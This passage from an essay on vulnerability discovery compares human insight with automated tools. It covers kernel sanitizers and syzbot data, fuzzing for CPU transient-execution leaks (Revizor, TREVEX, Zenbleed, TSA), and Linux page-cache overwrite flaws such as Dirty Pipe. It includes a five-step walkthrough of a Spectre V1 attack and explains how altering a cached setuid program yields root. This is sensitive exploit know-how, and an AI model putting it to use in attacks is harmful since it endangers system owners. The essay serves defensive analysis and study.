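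KMSAN does the same for uninitialized memory, which the kernel uses before storing anything in it. It tracks uninitialized values as the kernel copies them and reports one only when it matters, for example when the kernel bases a decision on it or passes it to a user's program. This class was also already known. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Kernel Memory Sanitizer (KMSAN)* compares the tool to an existing one for ordinary programs, and Linux previously had a cruder detector, KMEMCHECK.

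KCSAN looks for data races, in which two parts of the kernel access the same data at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it. In *Finding race conditions with KCSAN*, Corbet (2019) explains that these errors are hard to find by hand because the code added to track one down often makes it disappear. According to the Linux news site LWN, KCSAN applies the definition of a data race in the kernel's formal memory model, which predates the tool. Elver (2019), who announced the tool in *Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN)*, credits an earlier detector, DataCollider, as the inspiration.

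In each case people understood the class of bug first and then wrote a detector, and the number of known bugs jumped when the detector came into use. Slashdot's *Google Finds Hundreds Of Data-Race Conditions In The Linux Kernel* (2019), citing the Linux site Phoronix, reports that KCSAN found over 300 distinct data races in two days. Potapenko's *Add KernelMemorySanitizer infrastructure* (2022) reports that KMSAN found more than 300 bugs over a few years, most of them with syzkaller's help.

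The size of the jump overstates the harm, at least for data races, many of which are harmless in practice. A year after the announcement, the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *LPC2020 KCSAN* (2020) listed about 350 open reports and only about 60 known fixes, and described filtering and prioritizing as the biggest challenge. A detector also misses timing errors that break the program's logic without violating the memory model, because it has no information about the order of events the programmer intended.

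In a study of 695 syzbot bugs, sanitizers helped find 42%. Most of the others produced other signs of a bug, such as a warning that a developer had placed in the code, a fatal access to an invalid address, or an alarm that a task had hung. The last two are about as broad as the 1990 study's crash-or-hang rule, so syzkaller can in principle find bugs of a class that nobody has described. But those bugs have to make the kernel misbehave visibly. Dirty Pipe, a 2022 logic flaw that let ordinary users overwrite files they were only allowed to read, doesn't trigger any sanitizer.

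### New places to search

The other way to find more bugs is to extend syzkaller to a part of the kernel it couldn't reach before. USB is the best-known example. Ordinary system calls test how the kernel responds to programs on the computer, but a USB driver also has to handle input from whatever device someone plugs in. Andrey Konovalov extended syzkaller to emulate USB devices, and *Fuzzing the Linux Kernel* (Konovalov, 2022) reports that this found more than 300 bugs.

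Suspicion played some part in the choice of USB as a fuzzing target. Researchers had shown by 2014 that a malicious USB device could take over a computer, so it was reasonable to expect that drivers trusted devices too much. The fuzzer then identified which drivers did and how they failed.

On 20 September 2020, syzkaller's developers added descriptions for 20 filesystems at once. One of these filesystems, NILFS, had contained a memory leak since August 2014. Syzbot had been running for three years but had no way to reach the leak until the descriptions were added. It found the leak 57 days later.

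### What delayed discovery

Syzbot had reported more than 13,500 bugs to the kernel's mailing lists since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF (2025)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025), the syzbot team's slides for that year's Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. Not all of these bugs led to a fix. *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,479 reported bugs and 530 fixes for the first eight months of 2024.

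*SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) found that bugs had existed for just over 405 days on average before syzbot found them. At the time of the study, syzbot had reported 5,570 bugs, and developers had fixed 4,604 of them. Those totals do not show how long syzbot takes to find a bug or how many bugs it misses.

The researchers wanted to know for how much of that time syzbot could have found each bug. For each one, their tool rebuilt old versions of the kernel, syzkaller and the descriptions, and fuzzed each combination briefly to see whether the bug appeared. By repeatedly halving the range of dates, it located the change that first made the bug findable. Doing this for 559 bugs took three and a half months.

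On average, syzbot could not have found a bug during the first 331 of the 405 days, and could have found it only in the last 74. Faster computers would not have shortened the first period.

For bugs older than syzbot, these averages count time only from July 2017, when syzbot found its first bug, so the bugs' true age is greater. The study began with 1,159 bugs but dropped more than half, mostly because they were too hard to reproduce, which probably makes the 74-day average too low. The paper also gives the same averages for its pilot study of 20 bugs, presumably because of an editing error. A few very old bugs also raise the average. *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025) gives a median discovery time of 51 days across syzbot's reports, with a quarter taking longer than 291 days.

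A later version of the study, in which Bursey and colleagues extended the analysis to 695 bugs, breaks down what made each one findable.

| What made the bug findable | Share of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as syzbot could find it from the start | 31.5% | A timing error that syzbot found after 13 days |
| An ordinary change to the kernel | 23.3% | A new warning about malformed USB requests |
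| A new or updated description | 20.6% | The memory leak in NILFS |
| The fix of another bug that got in the way | 13.8% | A rare fault in KVM, the kernel's support for virtual machines, behind a common one |
| Another change to syzkaller | 10.5% | Ready-made virtual devices for testing WireGuard, a private-network tool |
| A new or improved sanitizer | 0.3% | Two bugs in all |

The main sanitizers were largely finished before syzbot started, so their effect was present from the first day. This explains why the last row looks odd beside the 42% of bugs that sanitizers helped to find. The jump is easier to see with KMSAN, which came later. Bursey and colleagues separately examined eight bugs that KMSAN found around the time it was added, and traced four of them directly to the change that added it.

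The USB warning shows that what a fuzzer finds can depend heavily on its oracle. Since February 2015, a driver for television receivers had been sending certain requests marked with the wrong data direction. These requests just failed, so no fuzzer could have detected the bug. In May 2021 a developer added a check that prints a warning for such requests, and syzbot reported the bug two days later. Syzbot had very likely triggered the bug before then, but no check flagged it as a failure.

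Other changes exposed bugs by chance. A joystick driver used a pointer to memory that might already have been freed, but the pointer usually still pointed to valid memory, so KASAN reported no error. Then a developer changed how Btrfs, an unrelated filesystem, compresses small items in memory. The driver's pointer sometimes landed on one of those items, and after the change it pointed past the item's end.

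Bursey and colleagues also checked whether syzbot could have found 30 recent Linux CVEs. It could not have found 13 of them, seven because of missing or incomplete descriptions. In one of these seven, the kernel freed the same memory twice, a long-known kind of error. Syzkaller's description of the relevant system call lacked one flag that would have led to the faulty code. So a fuzzer that finds nothing may have missed even a well-known class of flaw because its descriptions don't cover the way to the faulty code.

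### Diminishing returns

How likely is it that further fuzzing will turn up something new? A standard estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it during wartime codebreaking. If *n* is the number of tests so far and *f*₁ is the number of distinct findings that have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

To see why, we can pick one of the *n* tests at random and treat it as the last. It would have shown something new only if its finding appeared exactly once across all *n* tests. The share of such tests is *f*₁/*n*.

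Suppose a fuzzer has run a million tests and triggered 60 different crashes, 10 of them only once. The chance that the next test triggers a new crash is about 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. At 100 tests a second, the next new crash should come after about 17 minutes. As more of the crashes recur, the number triggered only once (*f*₁) shrinks while the number of tests (*n*) grows, so the wait gets longer.

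If a million tests produce no failures, the estimated chance of failure per test is zero, which is too optimistic. The usual correction is to use the highest chance of failure that would not make a million clean tests surprising. At 95% confidence, this is about 3/*n* for *n* tests, or 3 in a million here.

Both calculations assume that tests are independent draws from an unchanging source. They can only be rough for syzbot, because syzkaller learns from its corpus and the kernel changes every day. They also depend on recognizing when different crashes come from the same bug. If one bug is counted as 50 different crashes, it can inflate *f*₁ and make the fuzzer look further from running out of new bugs to find than it is.

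In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how bug discovery scales with the number of machines. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halves the time a fuzzer takes to find the same bugs. But finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines, because each additional bug multiplies the number needed by a constant factor.

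A simple model explains the difference. Suppose one bug appears once in 1,000 tests, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. After *n* tests, the fuzzer has probably found most of the bugs that appear more often than once in *n*, so doubling the number of tests adds about one bug. Finding ten more bugs takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many tests, while finding the first few twice as fast takes only twice as many machines.

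Bursey and colleagues ran syzkaller on different numbers of virtual machines from the same starting corpus. It took about 44 hours to find three quarters of the bugs in the comparison with 5 machines and about 12 hours with 20, so quadrupling the machines made the search a little under four times as fast. With 30 machines the time rose again, which they attributed to an overloaded host computer.

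Syzbot's yearly totals have not fallen as this arithmetic might suggest. It produced 1,479 reports in early 2024, up from 944 in the same months of 2023. The arithmetic assumes a fixed program, but Linux keeps changing. In the later data of Bursey and colleagues, 68 of the 185 bugs that syzbot found in 2020 had entered the kernel that same year. For 2023, the figure was 32 of 51. Syzbot increasingly finds recently introduced bugs, while new descriptions and detectors expose some of the older ones.

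The more serious limit is that both the estimate and the cost curve count only what the oracle can detect. Shortly before KCSAN first ran, a Good-Turing estimate for syzkaller would have left out every data race that did not also cause a visible failure. The 300 races that KCSAN then found in two days would not have contradicted the estimate, because it did not cover them. A low chance of new findings therefore means that one search, with one set of checks, is close to exhausted. It does not measure how many bugs remain in classes that the checks cannot detect. Language models have since found kernel bugs by reading source code, without needing a crash, so their findings need not lie on the same curve.

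### The best candidate for a new class

Most of syzbot's reports clearly fit the claim that people discover classes and machines find variants. The best candidate for an exception is a group of filesystem crashes that Nogikh mentioned in 2023. A filesystem relies on the records it reads from the disk, but while it is in use, a program with enough privileges can bypass it and change those records by writing directly to the disk. Syzkaller had descriptions for both using a filesystem and writing directly to the disk, and it combined them in many ways, which produced what Nogikh calls a big class of unwanted reports.

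The false assumption is that nothing else will change the disk while the filesystem is using it. This resembles the Win32k class, where code relied on an object that could change during a callback. The assumption is specific enough to suggest a remedy, and Jan Kara, a filesystem developer, proposed a kernel option that forbids writing to a disk in use. This would prevent the whole group of crashes without repairing each filesystem. Weimer had taken the same approach with bash when he kept untrusted input from reaching the parser.

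| Question | Typical sanitizer report | Writes to a disk in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | People, long before syzkaller | Probably people, since the danger was well known |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | People with this class in mind | People, mostly with rules much broader than the class |
| Who chose where to search? | People, usually with no particular flaw in mind | People who described each operation, apparently without this combination in mind |
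| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | People, before the search began | People, from a pile of machine reports |

The hazard behind this candidate was known before syzkaller. Disk-repair programs have long warned administrators not to run them on a filesystem in use, because changing the disk underneath it can ruin the data. Syzkaller showed how many ways such changes can crash the kernel. Many developers would deny that these crashes are flaws, since anyone who can write directly to the disk can already do great damage. The candidate is at most a partial counterexample under a narrow definition of the class, and it is weaker than the C shell crash.

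The lack of a better candidate suggests that few of syzbot's bugs had a previously unknown kind of cause. Developers had fixed 4,604 of these bugs by early 2024, and to fix a bug properly someone usually has to work out its cause. If many of the causes had been of an unknown kind, someone would likely have remarked on it. This is better evidence than the raw number of reports, but it only concerns flaws that make a kernel visibly fail.

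A new class of failure is hard to notice in syzbot's reports, because each title gives only the symptom and the function where it appeared, such as an out-of-bounds read in a routine that receives network packets. A developer then fixes that function and moves on. Even Miller and colleagues, who had only a few dozen failures to study, missed the class behind the C shell crash. Sorting the thousands of fixes by the false assumption behind each bug would be a better test for new classes than counting reports.

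## 2018 onward: The search for CPU leaks after Spectre and Meltdown

Syzkaller works because a faulty kernel often crashes or prints a warning. A processor that leaks secrets usually does neither, and programs on it still get the right results. People therefore had to work out what a leak looks like before a fuzzer could search for one. They did this in 2017 with Spectre and Meltdown, and an early tool mostly recombined what they had found. Later tools used broader rules, which let them find a few kinds of leak that nobody had described.

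### Work that the processor discards

When a processor reaches a branch whose condition is still unknown, it saves time by predicting the outcome and continuing along the predicted path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and restarts from the branch. Researchers call this discarded work transient execution. It leaves the program's own data unchanged, but anything it loaded from memory stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The next access to that data is measurably faster.

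Spectre exploits wrong predictions. Suppose a piece of trusted software contains this line:

`if (x < size) y = table[64 * array[x]];`

The check should keep `x` inside the array. An attacker who can choose `x` and can also read `table` gets around it in five steps:

1. The attacker runs the line many times with valid values of `x`, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then supplies an `x` far past the end of the array, where the memory holds a secret byte, say 83.
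3. The processor predicts success, reads the 83 and loads the table entry at position 64 × 83.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the work, but the entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times an access to each of the 256 possible entries, and number 83 is the fast one.

The factor of 64 gives each possible value its own cache line, because a cache stores memory in lines of 64 bytes.

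In a Meltdown attack, a program tries to read kernel memory, which the processor should refuse. Many processors fetched the value slightly before raising the error, and in between the program could use the value to load a table entry as before. This needs no wrong prediction. *Transient-Execution Attacks*, by a co-discoverer of both flaws, explains that in Spectre the processor acts on an educated guess, while in Meltdown it carries on with work that it will discard anyway.

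### How people reached the class

Gruss (2025) writes in *Side-Channel Security* that four teams independently discovered the flaws in 2017 and that an embargo kept the flaws secret until the start of 2018. The discoverers were Jann Horn at Google's Project Zero, the cryptographer Paul Kocher, engineers at Cyberus Technology, and a group at Graz University of Technology that included Gruss.

The researchers who discovered Spectre and Meltdown reasoned about how processors work and then tested their ideas. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method of the time as reading public documentation and patents, followed by laborious experiments. Anders Fogh, later a co-author of the Spectre paper, came close to the discovery in July 2017, when he published an attempt to read kernel memory through transient execution. His reasoning was sound, but his test leaked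 nothing and he reported a negative result. His case shows that a test can miss a vulnerability even when the tester is looking for the right class of failure.

The false assumption behind both flaws is that discarded work leaves no trace an attacker can use. This assumption passes the test of abstraction set out earlier, because many processors from several manufacturers relied on it and it suggests specific tests and defences. The survey *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) also treats the 2018 disclosures as the start of a new class.

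### Variants by taxonomy and by recombination

In 2019, a group that included several of the original discoverers carried out the first systematic search for variants, without a fuzzer. They sorted the known attacks into a taxonomy, classifying Spectre attacks by the kind of predictor involved and by where the attacker trains it, for instance in the victim's own program or in a separate one. They classified Meltdown attacks by the kind of error that the forbidden access raises. Some combinations had no known attack, so the researchers tried them and found seven previously overlooked attacks, including two new Meltdown variants. They used a table and some experiments to do work that, according to the claim, machines do.

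Transynther, a tool from 2020, automated a narrower search. It took short instruction sequences from known Meltdown-type attacks, altered and recombined them, and ran the results to see whether anything leaked. It searched for variants of Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS), a group of leaks disclosed in 2019 in which a faulty load briefly receives leftover data from the processor's internal buffers. Transynther found new variants that affect only certain memory operations, such as fast string copying, and its developers turned them into an attack called Medusa that recovered encryption keys.

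A tool that starts from known attacks will mostly find variants of them. In *Phantom Trails*, de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues criticize fuzzers for processor designs because templates of known vulnerabilities risk fitting the search too closely to old cases. Their detector uses no templates. On BOOM, an open processor design, it found all the already known Spectre and Meltdown variants within 24 hours, plus a new Spectre variant involving the loop predictor.

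### Revizor and the contract

Revizor, which researchers at Microsoft and several universities published in 2022, starts from a description of permitted behaviour called a speculation contract. The contract specifies what a program may reveal through the cache, including which instructions reveal something and what the processor may do speculatively. In the strictest contract the researchers used, loads and stores reveal their addresses, and no speculation takes place.

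Revizor generates random programs and random inputs. It runs each program in an emulator, which records what the contract permits an attacker to see (the contract trace), and on the real processor, where it records changes to the cache (the hardware trace). Let C(*a*) stand for the contract trace that a program produces with input *a*, and H(*a*, *s*) for its hardware trace when the processor starts in internal state *s*. The processor complies if every program, every pair of inputs *a* and *b*, and every state *s* satisfy this rule:

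if C(*a*) = C(*b*), then H(*a*, *s*) = H(*b*, *s*).

Two inputs that should look the same to an attacker under the contract must also look the same on the chip. Revizor never compares a contract trace with a hardware trace, so the emulator doesn't have to imitate the processor's internal design, which manufacturers keep secret.

Oleksenko and colleagues give an example that Revizor can solve with a ten-line program. In essence, the program loads from address A if the number A equals 10, and from address B otherwise. Two earlier inputs with other values of A have trained the processor to expect the load from B. Revizor then runs two inputs in which A is 10.

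| Input | Contract trace | Addresses the processor loads | Cache lines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 70 | 10 | 70 (transiently), then 10 | 1 and 0 |
| A = 10, B = 40 | 10 | 40 (transiently), then 10 | 0 only |

The line number is the address divided by 64, rounded down. The contract traces are identical but the hardware traces differ, so the value of B has leaked and Revizor reports a violation, in this case Spectre's first variant, V1.

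A looser contract permits leaks after wrongly predicted branches, so the contract traces become "70, 10" and "40, 10". Because these differ, the rule allows the hardware traces to differ too, and Revizor does not report a violation. Once people understand a leak, they can add it to the contract and use Revizor to look for others.

### Known leaks and new variants

The researchers tested two Intel processors, Skylake and the newer Coffee Lake, for up to 24 hours per combination of contract and set-up. In some runs they also triggered microcode assists, which are slow built-in routines that a processor uses for rare tasks.

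| Set-up | When a violation appeared | Cause, as the researchers diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Skylake, arithmetic only | None in 24 hours | |
| With memory access | About 2 hours | Spectre V4, in which a load overtakes an earlier store and reads the old value |
| With memory access and division | Over 20 hours, once the contract permitted V4 | New variant of V4 that reveals how long a division takes |
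| The same, with Intel's V4 patch | None in 24 hours | |
| V4 patch, memory access and branches | Several minutes | Spectre V1 |
| The same, with division | Within 24 hours, once the contract permitted V1 | New variants of V1 |
| V4 patch, memory access and assists | About 10 minutes | MDS |
| The same on Coffee Lake, which has a hardware fix for MDS | Within 10 minutes | LVI-Null, in which a load briefly returns zero |

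The new variants depend on whether a load reaches the cache before the processor discards the work. An earlier division takes longer with some numbers than with others, so the numbers determine the outcome of this race.

By itself, this campaign supports the claim, because Revizor found known leaks and variants of them, and people diagnosed every violation by hand. But the strict contract contains nothing about branches or predictions, and cryptographers had relied on roughly the same assumption for years when they wrote code whose memory accesses did not depend on secret keys. Someone could have written that contract before 2018, and a tool like Revizor would then have found Spectre V1 within minutes. With Shellshock, by contrast, someone had to suspect the feature itself before they could come up with a suitable rule.

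The assist experiments needed more prior knowledge. The researchers already knew that assists could leak, so they changed a setting in the memory tables to provoke assists.

Revizor found no violations in 24 hours with the V4 patch on, and the researchers concluded that the patch also stops their new variant of V4. The test is weak evidence for this, because the variant had taken more than 20 hours to appear without the patch. If violations arrive at random after an average wait of 20 hours, a 24-hour run would miss the variant with probability e^(−24/20), or about 30%, even if the patch had no effect on it. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since the patch disables the shortcut that V4 exploits.

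Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* reports that slow search had also hindered the discovery of entirely new classes of leak. Improvements made Revizor up to a hundred times faster, and it then found two previously unknown kinds on Intel and AMD processors. In one, instructions that compare or scan strings transiently read past the end of the string. In the other, 64-bit division on Intel chips transiently ignores part of its input and produces a wrong result.

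A later Revizor study found another leak, Divider State Sampling (DSS). According to Microsoft's *Revizor*, a list of the tool's discoveries, a division by zero can transiently return a value that depends on an earlier division, even one by more privileged software. Developers of Linux and other operating systems issued patches in response.

### Transient Scheduler Attacks

The early versions of Revizor tested only code that runs inside the kernel. An attacker's program normally runs elsewhere, such as in an ordinary process or in a virtual machine that shares a cloud server with other customers. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool to test the boundaries between such domains.

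A person writes a template that fixes the order of events, and the tool fills in random instructions. For example, the host runs 64 random instructions, clears certain buffers and hands over to a virtual machine, which runs another 64 while the tool measures the cache. A test counts as a failure if the victim's data affects what the attacker measures, except through the addresses the victim uses and the paths its code takes, which operating systems already let attackers see.

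Suppose the victim adds 1 to a number stored at some address. In two runs the address is the same but the number differs. An attacker may learn the address, so if the measurements differ between the runs, something about the number must have leaked.

Switching between domains runs internal code that makes the measurements noisy, so the tool repeats each measurement many times and uses a statistical test to compare the two sets of results. The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days, with only two false alarms. The tool found every known type of leak that could appear in their set-up, and four new ones.

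All four new leaks affected AMD processors. Two let ordinary programs infer the contents of privileged registers. The other two exposed memory contents, and AMD named them Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA):

- TSA-L1 involves the cache. To find data quickly, the processor compares short tags derived from addresses. A load can match a tag although the cache holds no valid data for it, and it then briefly completes with the wrong data.
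- TSA-SQ involves the queue of values waiting to go to memory. A load can match an earlier store whose value isn't ready yet, and it then briefly receives whatever an older store left in the same slot.

In both, a load signals completion before it has valid data. The leaked data can belong to the kernel or to another virtual machine.

The researchers reported the leaks in June 2024, and AMD disclosed them in July 2025. The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) credits the study with uncovering them, but according to the server manufacturer Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, AMD discovered the new side channel while investigating the researchers' report. Both accounts can be right if the tool produced the first examples and AMD's engineers worked out what they had in common. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes TSA as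 new speculative side-channel attacks related to instruction timing.

A third member of the TSA group followed in 2026. According to The Hacker News' *hardware security* page, Google Cloud warned customers in November about three TSA flaws in AMD's Turin server processors. Two were the original pair, which AMD now says affect this generation differently, and the third, CVE-2026-0004, was new.

TSA is a better partial counterexample than the C shell crash. Automated testing found the first instances, the rule that flagged them did not refer to this mechanism, and the people who chose where to search suspected the boundaries in general. Human foreknowledge still played a large part, because the method depends on the insight of 2017 and one step in the generator redirects memory accesses across the boundary specifically to provoke leaks like Meltdown.

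TSA also resembles MDS, since in both a load briefly receives leftover data. Linux's fix reuses the buffer-clearing instruction from its MDS defence. If the class is defined as "loads that return leftover data", TSA is a variant of it. The narrower definition, in which a load signals completion too early, identifies a specific design fault and would help an engineer find others like it. I find no neutral way to choose between the two definitions, and the case for calling TSA a new class depends on the narrower one.

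### TREVEX and its rule without a contract

*TREVEX* (Weber, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), from the CISPA research centre in Germany, argues that people had found most transient execution attacks by hand, and that earlier tools either looked for variants or needed strict assumptions, such as a contract or an emulator. The TREVEX tool needs neither and looks for a transient flow of data between two programs that should be separate.

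SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026) explains the procedure. An attacker program and a victim program run side by side on the same processor core and execute the same instruction or similar ones. This fills the processor's internal buffers with the victim's data, even if nobody knows which buffers the instruction uses. The attacker program then uses its own result to load a table entry, as in step 3 of the Spectre example. If the correct result is 5, only entry 5 should be in the cache. If entry 17 is there as well, the processor must briefly have worked with a wrong value.

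The researchers tested about 14,000 instructions on each of 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin. They ran 100 test cases per instruction 100 times each, for a total of about 140 million runs per chip in 25 hours. TREVEX rediscovered Meltdown and MDS. According to CISPA's *Trevex* page, TREVEX was also the first fuzzer to detect Downfall, a leak that a researcher had disclosed in 2023.

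TREVEX still depends partly on knowledge of earlier attacks. Weber and colleagues write that insights from those attacks informed its techniques, and filling unknown buffers with a victim's data makes sense only to someone who knows about MDS. The tool looks only for leaks caused by wrong data, not those caused by wrongly predicted branches, as in Spectre V1.

### The dispute over what is new

The main new discovery was Floating Point Divider State Sampling (FP-DSS), which affects AMD's Zen and Zen+ processors. It leaks leftover data from the unit that divides fractional numbers. Weber and colleagues call it a novel attack and report that even a malicious website can use it to steal data. AMD (2026) gave it its own CVE number, CVE-2025-54505, but rated its severity low, partly because privileged code seldom uses such arithmetic.

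FP-DSS closely resembles DSS, as its name suggests. In both, a divider can return leftovers from an earlier division. On that description FP-DSS is a variant of DSS, not a new class, even though AMD issued a number for it. However, Revizor had found DSS, so in this case a machine found the first known instance and another machine found the variant.

AMD disputed the novelty of another TREVEX finding. In 2021, researchers had described Floating Point Value Injection (FPVI), in which an unusual calculation triggers a microcode assist and the processor briefly passes on a wrong result. Their examples used denormal inputs, numbers so close to zero that the processor stores them in a special format. TREVEX triggered the same effect on AMD chips with ordinary inputs. It multiplied two numbers near 10⁻²⁶⁹, whose product of about 10⁻⁵³⁸ is far below the smallest positive double-precision number,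 about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

The researchers first reported this as a new issue. AMD (2026) placed it under the existing CVE-2021-26314 because the earlier descriptions did not require denormal inputs. SecWest considers this defensible, since AMD's recommended setting, which rounds all denormal numbers to zero, stops both forms. But a defence that only checks for denormal inputs would miss the new form. The broader description of FPVI therefore leads to a better fix, which is a good reason to prefer it and to call the new trigger a variant.

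Researchers have an interest in calling an attack new because they get more credit for it, while a manufacturer that calls it a variant can treat it as something its customers have already been told how to handle. On the project page, "novel" explicitly includes new variants and known flaws on chips not previously known to have them. AMD gave similar answers to other reports. In *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution*, AMD classed a technique for chaining fragments of speculative code as an extension of known Spectre issues. But it has also described TSA as new.

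### Zenbleed

Tavis Ormandy, who had found the first follow-up bug in bash, discovered Zenbleed in 2023 while fuzzing processors at Google. It affects AMD's Zen 2 generation and is the strongest candidate for a leak found by an automated search that relied on almost no knowledge of the class.

Ormandy's fuzzer generated a random program, then made a second version with instructions inserted between the steps to make the processor finish each one before starting the next. Working ahead should never change a program's final result, so if the two versions ended with different values, the processor had made a mistake. Ormandy guided the search with the processor's built-in event counters, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer uses newly reached code.

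Zenbleed comes from a mistake in how a processor handles registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. One instruction sets the upper half of a large register to zero, which the processor does by marking that half as zero and releasing its storage for other uses. If the instruction was on a wrongly predicted path, the processor removes the mark, but by then the storage may hold another program's data. The program that ran the instruction can then read that data directly, without timing the cache.

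This resembles a use-after-free error in ordinary software, except that it happens inside the processor. The comparison rule did not describe such an error, or leaks of any kind. Someone could have written the rule long before Spectre, simply to test whether the processor computes correctly.

It is less clear whether Zenbleed began a class. Researchers had already disclosed ÆPIC Leak, an Intel flaw that also lets a program read leftover data directly, in 2022, so Zenbleed was not the first of that broader kind. Its more specific mechanism, in which the processor recovers incorrectly from a wrong prediction and exposes reused register storage, is more likely to be new. But no comparable family of flaws has followed, so the evidence that Zenbleed began a class is weak.

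### Attacks found without these tools

People have continued to find Spectre variants themselves. In September 2026, researchers at VUSec in Amsterdam and Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa disclosed Branch Target Reuse. Their key insight, quoted in The Hacker News, is that after a program replaces code, the processor can keep its predictions about where the old code jumped. An attacker can use these predictions to steer transient execution into the wrong part of the new code.

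A month earlier, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan at MIT had published Interrupt Injection. Linux protects itself by clearing harmful predictions before the kernel can use them. The attacker times a hardware interrupt to arrive just after the clearing, which makes it possible to corrupt the predictions again. On one AMD processor with all default defences on, the attack read kernel memory at about 5.5 bytes a second.

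Revizor could not have found Interrupt Injection in the set-ups described above, because it switches interrupts off to reduce noise in its measurements. The original version also avoided loops and ran on a single core with no second program beside it. These choices make violations easier to trust, but they exclude some attacks that Revizor could not find even with a longer run.

### Who did what

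| Question | Spectre and Meltdown | TSA | FP-DSS | Zenbleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | People, in four teams | A machine (Revizor) | A machine (TREVEX), after Revizor had found the related DSS | A machine (Ormandy's fuzzer) |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | People with this class in mind | People, with a rule broader than the class but based on transient execution | People who had leftover data in mind | A person, with a rule much broader than the class |
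| Who chose where to search? | People who suspected that working ahead was dangerous | People who expected leaks at these boundaries, but not this mechanism | People, who covered most instructions | A person, apparently without this flaw in mind |
| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | People | People, mainly at AMD | People | A person explained the flaw, but the class is doubtful |

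Spectre and Meltdown fit the claim well. If classes are defined narrowly, TSA and Zenbleed are partial counterexamples, while FP-DSS is a variant. If the class is transient execution as a whole, which people discovered in 2017, both TSA and FP-DSS are variants. Zenbleed still fits the claim poorly because its rule was not based on that discovery.

In every case, people recognized what the tool had found. Revizor outputs a random program and a pair of inputs that should be indistinguishable but aren't, without explaining why. For TSA, the explanation involved details such as how the cache matches its tags, which AMD's engineers could look up in their own design. Outside researchers, or any machine with access only to the chip, would have had to infer those details from experiments.

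## 2022 to 2026: Page-cache overwrites in Linux and code search by language models

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model that reads source code can find flaws that never cause a crash. In spring 2026, one such AI tool found Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of most Linux machines. A person had suspected where such flaws might be and included this in the tool's instructions. Within three weeks of the announcement, researchers had disclosed several more flaws with the same effect, though not all had the same cause.

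### Variant analysis as a deliberate practice

Variant analysis, which means finding a flaw by starting from an earlier one, is an established method. Stone (2022) describes three ways to do it. Researchers can look for the same pattern in other code, audit the faulty component more thoroughly, or work out why a fuzzer missed the flaw and change the fuzzer. They generally need to understand the cause of the first flaw before doing any of this, because otherwise they can't tell what counts as similar.

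Attackers also use variants. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), from Google's Project Zero, found that 25% of the exploited zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least 9 of 18 exploited zero-days were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. The count for the whole year was 17 of 41, according to *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

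Many of these variants are more similar to the original bug than they need to be to belong to the same class. In Chrome, as in the Win32k case described earlier, developers had blocked the first exploit's path without fixing the cause. In Apple's browser engine, WebKit, a 2016 change undid a fix from 2013. Only a few entries look like the result of a wider search, such as a flaw in Google's Pixel phones that repeated a known Linux bug in a different part of the kernel. The figures are therefore mainly evidence of incomplete fixes, and they do not show whether people or tools found the variants.

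### Changing a file that one may only read

The flaws of 2026 involve the page cache. When a program reads a file, Linux copies the data from the disk into this cache in memory, usually in pages of 4 kilobytes. Other programs that later read or run the file get the cached copy.

The splice system call avoids further copying by passing references to these pages between parts of the kernel. This is safe as long as the receiving code only reads the pages. If it writes to one, it changes the file for every program on the machine, even if the user who started the operation has no permission to change the file.

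Normally the kernel marks a changed page as "dirty" and later saves it to disk. The faulty writes skip the marking, so the file on disk stays intact and the change lasts only until the kernel drops the page or the machine restarts. An attacker can still take over the machine by altering the cached copy of a program such as `su`, which runs with administrator rights no matter who starts it.

### Dirty Pipe

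Max Kellermann, a developer at a web-hosting company, found Dirty Pipe without looking for a security flaw. According to his article *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability*, a customer complained in April 2021 about a compressed log file that failed its checksum. The problem recurred, and when he eventually scanned the whole disk, he found 37 damaged files from the previous three months.

In every file, only the last eight bytes were wrong, and they were always the same. He finally recognized them as the start of a ZIP archive header. The only program that produced such headers had no permission to write to the logs. It used splice to send log files into a pipe, a channel between two programs, and then wrote the ZIP header into the same pipe.

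Kellermann concluded that the kernel must be at fault and wrote two tiny programs to test this. One kept writing the letter A to a file. The other kept splicing that file into a pipe and then writing the letter B to the pipe. Soon the file contained Bs. He found the change responsible in 17 steps by repeatedly halving the range of 185,011 changes between a kernel version without the bug and one with it.

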